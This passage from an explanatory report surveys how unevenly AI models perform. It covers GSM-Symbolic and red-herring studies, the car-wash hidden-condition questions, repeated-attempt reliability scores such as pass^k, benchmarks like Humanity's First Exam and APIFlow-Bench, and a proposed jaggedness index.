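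Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. When the analysis controlled for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant. One small model, phi-2, no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had understood the problems but calculated incorrectly. The larger numbers also help explain why so many models got worse together. All of them answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would show a drop.

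The drops that remain may reflect data contamination, because GSM-8K has been public since 2021. Mirzadeh and colleagues raise this possibility, and Długosz and colleagues found no other explanation for the drops in Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B. If memorisation is the cause, the original score was too high, and the score on the new versions is the better estimate of the model's ability.

Comparing the new versions with one another avoids this problem, since a model could not have memorised problems that the researchers had just generated. The gap between the best and worst of the 50 sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Every set uses the same 100 templates, so a model that either always or never solved each template would score the same on every set. A model with an 80% chance of solving every problem would have a gap of about 18 points by luck alone. The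 observed gaps are closer to 18 than to zero, so for these small models, solving a problem once was an unreliable sign that they would solve it again with different numbers.

A sibling puzzle became a popular example of this kind of failure. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina and colleagues asked models questions of the form "Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. Models that did well on standard benchmarks often failed, and their success varied widely when only the numbers of brothers and sisters changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models reason unreliably on simple tasks.

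Like the brand case, the puzzle is a single problem that models are known to get wrong, so it does not show how common such failures are. People in a hurry may also forget to count Alice. Because the puzzle is now well known, a current model may have seen it and its solution in training, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model has overcome the underlying weakness.

Newer models handle GSM-Symbolic's changes to the numbers much better. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it. Harder variants still lower performance. *GSM-SEM* changed the people, objects and relationships in a problem while trying to preserve the calculation, and reported an average drop of about 28% across 14 models in the strictest setting. The drops were larger on problems that earlier studies had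 already altered. When a problem has several changes at once, it is difficult to attribute a failure to any one of them.

### Irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported their largest drops in accuracy on a separate test, GSM-NoOp, which adds to each problem a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. If models routinely failed when an ordinary request contained an irrelevant fact, a high benchmark score would be of little use.

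The post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested whether the clauses were really irrelevant. Apple had not released its problems, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. At first, scores fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and it labeled only 117 of the 945 truly irrelevant. On those problems, the three models lost between zero and two points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from chance.

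GPT-4o belongs to the generation of models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, so its recovery suggests that ambiguous clauses caused much of the original drop. However, GPT-5.5 did the filtering, and if it misreads the same clauses that mislead other models, it will label them ambiguous and remove the items that show the failure. For example, it removed a clause saying that "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which many people would ignore without hesitation. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the labelling instead, it kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drop still disappeared. Labels from human raters would be better evidence than either model's.

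A larger experiment with harder problems did find a substantial drop. For *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York at Albany, wrote sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. He made a second version of each with a red herring, an irrelevant passage typically about 37 words long. He put each version to 38 models five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, which gave 45,402 usable answers.

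The models answered correctly 58.7% of the time without the red herring and about 12 points less often with it. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27 points, and barely changed for the other. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the drop caused by the red herring. Akimitsu has not published the problems, and both versions of each were new to the models, so memorised originals cannot explain the difference.

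Akimitsu concludes that "reasoning ability confers no protection", because models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference well within chance. This conclusion depends on measuring the loss in points. Models that reason by default started from 66.5% and still lost about a sixth of their correct answers, but models with no reasoning mode started from 44.3% and lost nearly a third.

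The models also rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10, in a separate request that told them not to solve it. These ratings predicted success poorly, except that models were much less accurate on the problems they rated hardest. Accuracy on the clean problems was 67% for the quarter rated easiest, 68% for the second quarter, 59% for the third and 38% for the quarter rated hardest.

The red herring lowered accuracy most on the problems that models had rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 on those rated hardest. Part of this gap is unavoidable because 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter had no correct answers even without the red herring, so their accuracy could not fall. When Akimitsu left out pairs in which the model was right less than half the time, the link between rated difficulty and the drop in accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

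The study's title also overstates its results. Models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. And a difficulty rating is not quite the same as confidence in an answer.

The main uncertainty is whether the passages were irrelevant. Akimitsu's design keeps the correct answer the same, but a careful economist might still consider a passage relevant. This can matter a lot, since most of the clauses written to be irrelevant in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* failed the audit. Akimitsu reasonably withholds the problems from the public to keep them out of training data, but offers them to researchers on request. The case for jaggedness would be much stronger if economists took the same exam and lost far fewer than 12 points.

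### Conditions that change the answer

Models can fail on a changed problem by using an irrelevant fact, but also by keeping a familiar method that a new condition has made invalid. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) altered problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and separated changes that leave the original solution method usable from changes that make it fail. Models, including early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, did much worse when the original method no longer worked, and they sometimes applied it anyway. Some of that drop is expected, since a problem that needs a new method may be harder.

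The car-wash question raises the same issue without mathematics. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that all four recommended walking. Walking 50 metres makes sense for most destinations, but the models missed that the car has to be there too. The question about the car repair shop, reported by The Indian Express, has the same catch.

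The AI company Opper then asked 53 models the question once each, and 42 recommended walking, according to the trade magazine R&D World. The magazine also reports IBM's objection that the episode reflects ambiguity about what the user wants as much as poor reasoning. For example, someone might want to walk over to check the prices. The episode also involves only one question, which spread because models failed it.

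Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, answer both objections with paired questions and human raters. The usual way of scoring the car-wash question can't distinguish a model that takes into account that the car has to be there from one that favours driving regardless of the errand. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash separates the two, because the car is no longer needed and the sensible answer is to walk.

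For seven models whose inner workings can be inspected, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each favoured "walk" over "drive" for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that based its answer on the need to have the car at the car wash would prefer driving there equally at every distance, but none of the seven did. In each model, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance, following a curve of nearly the same shape as the one for the coffee shop but shifted towards driving. Six models still favoured walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

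The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favoured driving, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. A large enough shift of this kind can still produce correct answers. In two related sets of questions, one varying the price and the other the distance to carry a heavy purchase, most models were right at every value tested.

An earlier version of the study reported that distance outweighed the goal of washing the car by a factor of 8.7 to 38 in six models, and R&D World repeated the figure. The current version gives this range much less weight because the ratio depended on what text the researchers substituted when they removed the distance or the goal. With neutral replacements, it ranged from 1.2 to 19.

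The researchers then wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices covering several kinds of hidden condition, including the car-wash kind. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged every version, and a pair entered the set only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed that answer. The researchers fixed the set before testing any model on it, so they could not select pairs because models failed them. They tested ten models in July 2026. The table gives the share of answers that chose the cautious option, which is correct only when the condition applies.

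| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

The differences were calculated from unrounded figures. A test with only the questions in which the condition applies would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, with a perfect score, but the model ranks fourth of the ten on the difference between the columns. Every model chose the cautious option unnecessarily more often than it missed a condition that applied. Nine of the ten were worse than the human raters at telling whether the condition applied, though the raters' score is inflated because the same ratings decided which pairs went into the set.

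These results suggest that current models handle most hidden conditions well but do worse when an object must be present at the destination. The models chose correctly 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition, and GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the average model said "drive" 46% of the time. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, found a similar weakness, with average accuracy of 40% on questions that hide a physical condition. The car-wash failure is therefore part of a pattern, which makes it more predictable than an isolated oddity.

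A model's score on a question can depend heavily on the instructions that come with it, so a single score doesn't measure the model alone. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with different sets of instructions. When the instructions contained only a short reasoning framework, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up run. When the same framework was part of a longer set of instructions, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials in one case and 6 of 20 in another.

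The short framework may have helped the model notice that the car had to be there, which its answers did mention. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to test such fixes on paired questions. They tried three sets of instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations made the model significantly better at telling when the condition applied. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions needed for the goal did not improve its answers when the condition applied, and made it choose the cautious option more often when the condition did not apply.

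*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also tests this weakness but reports far lower scores, largely because of how its questions were chosen. It uses 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that the request was impossible and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time.

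To build the set, the researchers gave each candidate question to a strong model and kept those it failed. When the model noticed the catch, they had the question rewritten to hide it better. Wu and colleagues state that the set is designed to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use. The brand case that Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted until GPT-4 failed has the same limitation. The set also contains no matching requests that could be fulfilled, so a model that looked for a catch in every question would score well.

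Li and colleagues also wrote 142 questions with hidden conditions, but did not keep hiding the catch further until a model failed. 14 models averaged 84.2% on these questions. The two studies used different models, questions and scoring, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of selection. Neither set of questions is a sample of what people ask chatbots.

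## Reliability on easy tasks across repeated attempts

A model that solves a problem and then fails a reworded version of it might also have failed the original on a second try. Chatbots usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Faghih and colleagues removed most of this chance variation to measure the effect of wording alone. Ordinary users still encounter it, and a tester who wants to know how much it affects the answers has to ask each question several times.

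### Two scores for repeated attempts

Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of answering a question correctly each time, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the odds on the next. Testers use two scores for *k* attempts:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ;
- pass^k, the chance that all of them succeed, which is *p*ᵏ.

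For a model that is right 97% of the time, the scores move apart quickly.

| Attempts | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | over 99.999% | 88.5% |
| 16 | over 99.999% | 61% |

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can run several versions of a program against the same checks and keep whichever works. It is useful only when someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, suits a company whose AI agent issues refunds, because an agent that succeeds on the second attempt has already sent one wrong refund.

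A model's chance of success varies across the questions in a benchmark. Its pass@k and pass^k are averages over those questions, so they depend on how its errors are distributed among them. For example, two models could both average 97% accuracy on the same 100 questions. If the first has a 97% chance on every question, its pass^4 is 88.5% and its pass@4 is nearly 100%. If the second always gets the same 97 questions right and the other three wrong, both of its scores are 97%. For a given average accuracy, concentrating the errors in fewer questions raises pass^k and lowers pass@k.

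If a model's errors are scattered at random, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts a 3% error rate to about 0.3%. If the model always fails the same three questions out of a hundred, a majority vote changes nothing, but a tester who finds those questions can warn people about them.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of easy questions scored on repeated attempts. Its name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest tasks it can do at all, and miss its floor, the easy tasks it can be relied on never to fail.

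The researchers began with posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes. They added public lists of failures and school-level reasoning tests to make a pilot set of 500 prompts, then sorted these into 23 separate skills, such as counting objects, doing basic arithmetic and obeying a strict instruction about format. For each skill they wrote new questions, called seeds. A seed had to test a single skill and meet two further requirements:

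- At least one of five models gave at least one wrong answer to it in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1.
- Reviewers agreed that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

These requirements left 321 seeds. The finished benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the 23 skills. Each family consists of a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Another asks how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" of a picture have no steam rising from them.

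DeepMind ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without web search or code. The models ranged from the most capable on the market to small, fast ones. DeepMind has published only 112 of the prompts to keep the answers out of training data.

The headline score, family pass^4, combines repeated attempts with variants of the kind used in reformulation tests. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, sixteen correct answers in all. If its chances of answering the four prompts correctly are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄, its chance of passing the family is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)⁴.

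The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored lowest of the five, at 80.5%. Faisal reports 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

The exponent exaggerates the differences between models. If errors fell evenly on all answers, a model with 90% accuracy would pass about 19% of families and one with 98% accuracy would pass 72%, so an eight-point gap on single attempts would become a gap of more than fifty points. The weakest model could therefore be right on most attempts at most questions despite its very low score.

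### Scattered or concentrated errors

If the top five models' errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, their single-attempt accuracy would imply family pass^4 scores of 52% to 72%. The actual scores run from 80.5% to 92.4%, so the errors must be concentrated. The degree of concentration is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8% of single attempts. The table shows what its family pass^4 would be if the 2.2% of answers it got wrong were distributed in different ways.

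| Where the wrong answers fall | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all prompts and attempts | 70% |
| On 2.2% of prompts, scattered among families, which the model fails every time | 91% |
| On 2.2% of families, in which the model fails every prompt every time | 98% |
| Actual score | 92.4% |

The actual score is close to what Astra would get if it always failed a few prompts but solved the others in the same families. That would be local jaggedness, since the prompts in a family are close variants. But Astra would also get this score if it made no mistakes in 126 families and got nearly three in ten answers wrong in the other ten. In that case, Astra would be weak on whole families, and chance would decide which attempts failed. Family pass^4 cannot distinguish these patterns because it counts a family as lost whether one answer is wrong or ten. The researchers could tell them apart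 by comparing the six answers to each prompt.

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, and present it as the distance between what a model can do and what it does every time. The top five models all score 100% on family pass@4, and the gap ranges from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 for the worst model. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. If one correct answer to any of the four prompts is enough, a model that always misread the neon sign in one layout and always read it correctly in another would still score 100% on family pass@4. Part of the gap could therefore come from models being unable to solve particular prompts, not from inconsistency between attempts.

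Some of the concentration may also come from ambiguity in the questions. Four people checked the seeds, and at least three of them answered each one correctly, but their average accuracy was 90.8%, lower than that of the best models. If the average covers those same seeds, exactly one person answered incorrectly on more than a third of them. Some of these errors may be slips, but people may also disagree about which mugs count as in the forefront. A model that consistently reads such a question differently from its author would fail it on every attempt.

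The raters' scores also make it less clear that the exam exposes failures on tasks people find easy. People beat the best models only if they are more consistent over sixteen answers, and four raters answering once each cannot show whether they are. A person with a 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly would pass only about 21% of families if the errors were independent, though people's errors are probably concentrated too.

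### What the filter does to the failure rate

DeepMind's seeds are easy questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. The five panel models made twenty attempts in total at each candidate question, and the filter kept only questions with at least one mistake. If all five models had the same chance of answering a question correctly, it would have passed the filter 2% of the time when that chance was 99.9%, 18% when it was 99%, and 88% when it was 90%. The filter therefore discarded nearly all the questions that models almost never fail, and these may make up most of the easy questions that people ask.

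Kelly and colleagues say they use this rule to remove tasks that were "already-saturated" in May and June 2026, when they wrote the seeds. That makes sense for a leaderboard, because a question that every model always answers correctly cannot help rank them. The rule also avoids running thousands of questions to find a few failures.

As with the consultants' brand case, the drawback is that the failure rate does not measure how common such failures are. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on 7.6% of families, but these were built from questions an earlier model had gotten wrong, so its rate on easy questions drawn at random is probably lower. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to know how many candidate questions the panel answered perfectly and also run new models on a sample of those.

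The make-up of the panel could also affect the ranking. It included two Google models, two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, so a question that only the Gemini models got wrong had two chances of entering the benchmark, while one that only GPT-5.5 got wrong had one. If new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, the benchmark would be somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. The size of this possible bias is unknown.

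Google will probably choose questions for future versions in a similar way. It launched the benchmark with a competition, open until 15 December, that offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, expects winning entries to help shape later versions.

The selected questions still provide evidence that some failures last. The panel consisted of models available by June, and newer models tested for the November release still lost families built from the same seeds. Their single-attempt results were nearly perfect and would have looked close to solved on a conventional benchmark.

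### Visual mistakes

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of all errors, and miscounting objects another 23%. Some of this concentration reflects the mix of questions, since 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, but prompts with images still had roughly twice as many wrong answers on average as text-only prompts.

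Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual errors than with text and symbolic tasks. A plausible explanation is that a model that misreads a picture at the outset then reasons about the wrong scene. Longer reasoning can catch an arithmetic slip, but if the model has mistakenly seen five mugs, recounting them from that impression will give five again.

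Because of this weakness, a tester who knows only that a question asks for objects to be counted in a picture can expect a higher error rate than on a text-only question. The 73% still covers only this exam's questions, which the researchers chose partly because failing them would look absurd, as misreading pictures of everyday objects tends to.

### Chance between attempts and differences between tasks

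A model's failures have two sources. It may succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others, or it may be better at some tasks than at others. Two attempts at each task are enough to separate them, using the identity

pass^1 × (1 − pass^1) = (pass^1 − pass^2) + (pass^2 − (pass^1)²).

The left side is the total variance of the results. The term pass^1 − pass^2 comes from chance between attempts and is zero if the model always gets the same result on the same task. The term pass^2 − (pass^1)² comes from differences between tasks and is zero if every task has the same chance of success. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on single attempts has a total variance of 0.09. If its pass^2 is 87%, chance accounts for 0.03 of that and differences between tasks for 0.06.

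*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, shows how the balance differs between weak and strong models. It tested 19 models on work with APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data and actions from one another. The researchers work for Postman, which makes tools for using APIs. In a typical task, a nightly data request has failed because an access token expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number. The benchmark has 467 tasks, of which 241 are single jobs and 226 are chains of up to 20 linked jobs. All the models used the same plain harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, and attempted each task five times.

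The share of tasks that models solved in at least one of five attempts ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share they solved in all five (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The gap between the worst and best models was thus 7 points on the first measure and 44 on the second. Some of this widening is arithmetic, as in DeepMind's exam, but models also differed greatly in how far their pass^5 fell below their average accuracy. The drop was 1.8 to 3.8 points for the strongest models, 14.6 for gpt-5-mini and 26.3 for gpt-5.4-mini.

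These scores put limits on how often each model's results were mixed.

| Result of five attempts at a task | Most consistent model | gpt-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 86.1% | 42.2% |
| Some succeed and some fail | at most 6.2% | at least 43.2% |
| All fail | at least 7.7% | at most 14.6% |

The strongest models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on a given task, so a second attempt seldom helps. gpt-5.4-mini can do most of the tasks but does many of them only some of the time, so a user who tries it once learns little about whether the next attempt will succeed. Its failures are still somewhat concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded on all five attempts at 42% of tasks, but would have done so on only 15% if it had its average 68.5% chance of success on every task.

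The most capable models are not always the most consistent. The inexpensive model deepseek-v4-flash had the highest pass@5 of all the models, at 92.3%, but a middling drop from its average to its pass^5. It would be one of the best models in the study for developers who could check its answers and retry, but less reliable for those who could not.

Differences between tasks may also reflect faults in a test. Every model failed 18 of the chains on every attempt, and these chains account for up to half of the tasks that the most consistent model always failed. In each of them, the grader checked intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention. A reference solution passed, so the tasks are solvable, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the missing instructions or the models' limits caused the failures. Repeated attempts cannot settle this, because a model would fail all five either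 way.

Wan and colleagues also filtered their tasks, in roughly the opposite direction from DeepMind. To ensure that each single job was solvable, they kept it only if a model weaker than the one that wrote it could complete it in at least three of ten attempts. As a result, 18 of the 19 models succeeded on 88% to 97% of single-job attempts. One company's models generated and checked the tasks, which may have given an advantage to the models from that company that the study ranked.

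The chains test the common argument that small error rates compound into frequent failure on long tasks. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try could still fail most multi-step tasks. If the steps are independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail more than half of 23-step tasks. Wan and colleagues checked this kind of prediction. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single jobs, which implies success on 35% of 20-job chains if failures are independent, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Across all the models, after excluding the groups of chains that contained most of the unsolved ones, the predicted success rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

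Part of this difference comes from the grading, since a chain's score depends mainly on its final job. The rest may come from errors clustering. A model that copes with the early jobs in one simulated company's system tends to cope with the later ones, so its failures fall in the same few chains. Success still drops from 93% on single jobs to 74% on the longest chains, because longer chains give the model more chances to meet something it handles badly. In the most common kind of failure on those chains, the agent did all the work correctly and then reported the result wrongly. Two of the nine simulated systems accounted for 167 of the 169 cases.

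## How uneven capability profiles are

Repeated attempts show how consistently a model handles one kind of task. Comparing its performance across kinds of task requires comparing scores in different units. For example, a model might answer 13 of the 15 questions in a mathematics contest and solve 41% of a set of visual puzzles. If people average 6 questions on the contest and 64% on the puzzles, the model is relatively weak at the puzzles, but if they average 14 questions and 20%, it is relatively weak at the contest.

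### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues turn such comparisons into a single number, the jaggedness index. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose the tasks and record the model's score on each, *x*.
2. For each task, subtract the human average, *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. The result, *z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, is the number of standard deviations between the model and the average person.
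3. Clip the extremes, so that any *z* above 3 becomes 3 and any *z* below −3 becomes −3.
4. Take the standard deviation of the clipped values across all *N* tasks: *J* = √( Σ(*z* − *z̄*)² / *N* ), where *z̄* is their average.

The index, *J*, can range from 0 to 3. It reaches 3 only if a model is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half.

The paper's worked example uses two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, who average 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. People average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

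| | AIME score | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 score | *z* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in about the top 3% of people on the contest and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values. It fell by 0.6 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the contest. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that Gemini's capabilities were becoming smoother. They use the example to illustrate the method, not to endorse the two benchmarks, and leave the measurement of real models to later research.

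Some of the smoothing occurs because scores cannot exceed full marks. A perfect score gives a *z* of 2.50 on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, so Gemini 3 Pro could gain only 0.21 more on the contest, however good it was at mathematics, but 1.10 more on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47. As models approach full marks, the index will move towards that value, even if their abilities beyond what the two tests measure are very different.

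Clipping stops one enormous *z*, such as a computer's lead over people at multiplication, from dominating the rest, but it also gives a model that is 30 standard deviations ahead of people the same score as one that is 3 ahead. On very easy tasks, it can give a small shortfall the same score as complete failure. If people average 99% with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scores 95% has a *z* of −4, which is clipped to −3, the same value a model that scores 0% receives. Morris and colleagues call the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a human percentile, or replacing the standard deviation with a measure based on the median, which extreme scores affect less.

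### Adding a third task

The example has only two tasks, and a third can change its conclusion. Suppose both Gemini models also took a third test and got the same *z* on it.

| *z* of both models on the third task | Index of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Index of Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No third task | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| −3 | 2.05 | 2.19 |

If both models score −1 on a third task, Gemini 3 Pro's profile is only slightly smoother than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a weakness of about that size, so a second barely changes its spread, but Gemini 3 Pro had none, so its spread grows. If both score −3, Gemini 3 Pro's profile is more jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Gemini 3 Pro is better on two of the tasks and equal on the third.

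The index also gives every task the same weight. If a tester splits visual perception into five tests and keeps mathematics as one test, perception counts five times as much as mathematics. Morris and colleagues discuss three ways of choosing the categories.

- Cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory. Psychologists' theories supply ten to twenty of them, few enough to fit in a summary. Such a list may omit skills that people lack, and researchers have yet to show that high scores on it translate into useful work.
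- Practical skills, such as writing and coding. These mean more to a buyer, but one American catalogue lists 232 work activities and a European one about 14,000 skills, so any short list involves arbitrary choices.
- The tasks that people actually give to AI. This is closest to a task population, but it changes as the technology and the economy do.

An index calculated from one of these lists could fall while an index from another rose, so a claim that models are becoming smoother applies only to the list of tasks used. These indices also don't measure local jaggedness, meaning uneven performance on similar items within a benchmark, because they are calculated from average scores on whole benchmarks.

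### Compared with whom?

Each *z* in the example depends on whose average the model is compared with, and the two benchmarks used different groups. The AIME average comes from contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from a more ordinary group. Most adults would answer few AIME questions correctly. If both models reached the limit of 3 on AIME when compared with average adults, the indices would be 2.01 and 1.26 instead of 1.50 and 0.91. Experts are the better comparison for judging whether a model could replace a professional programmer, but the average adult may be more useful for designing a public product, since users will expect the model to do whatever they can do themselves.

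Measured unevenness also depends on the units. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, expresses the best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline. On that scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 212% on the contest and 64% on the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 228% and 117%. The gap between the two tests shrinks by a quarter, but the jaggedness index shrinks by two-fifths, because the percentages don't reflect how much people's scores vary.

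Morris and colleagues compare models with groups because no single person is equally good at everything. A model with an index of zero would have a more even profile than almost anyone. How unusual the Gemini models' profiles would be in a person depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated in people. The table below shows the share of people whose two *z* values would be at least as far apart as each model's, assuming that human scores follow a bell curve.

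| Correlation between the two skills in people | Gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's | Gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 8 |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 24 |

Both correlations are assumed, and the real baselines come from different groups, so the figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's on these two tests would be uncommon in a person but not extremely rare.

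Which skills are strong and which are weak may matter more than the size of the gap. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) observes that people are jagged relative to one another, and worries that AI may be jagged "in an alien way" that institutions are not built to handle. His example is a system that is good at explaining biological weapons and bad at judging the intentions of the person asking. The jaggedness index cannot identify such a combination, because it would be the same for a model with the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

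### Measured profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI models with a well-educated adult across ten domains of human cognition. According to Ethan Mollick's account in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), the results showed models improving rapidly in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory. Language models do not permanently learn from new tasks, so a user may have to explain the same job again the next day. Mollick adds that newer models may already have changed this profile.

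If a tester averages scores across the ten domains, a high reading score offsets a low memory score, but in many jobs good reading can't make up for poor memory. Mollick describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to redo twelve Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies. The model did about twelve years of human work in two days, but it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to fill them.

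The AI Index uses a starker contrast to illustrate jaggedness. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. (The body of the same report gives 50.6% and 90.7%.)

These two results don't describe any one model, because Google's Deep Think earned the gold medal and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the top clock score. The unevenness was probably greater among Google's models alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's leading general model in mid-2025, read 18.9% of the clocks correctly, according to the leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page.

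The two results also use different human baselines. A gold medal puts a system among the best young mathematicians in the world, while the clock baseline originally came from five people. That sample is enough to establish that most adults can read most clocks, but too small to determine whether their average accuracy is nearer 85% or 95%.

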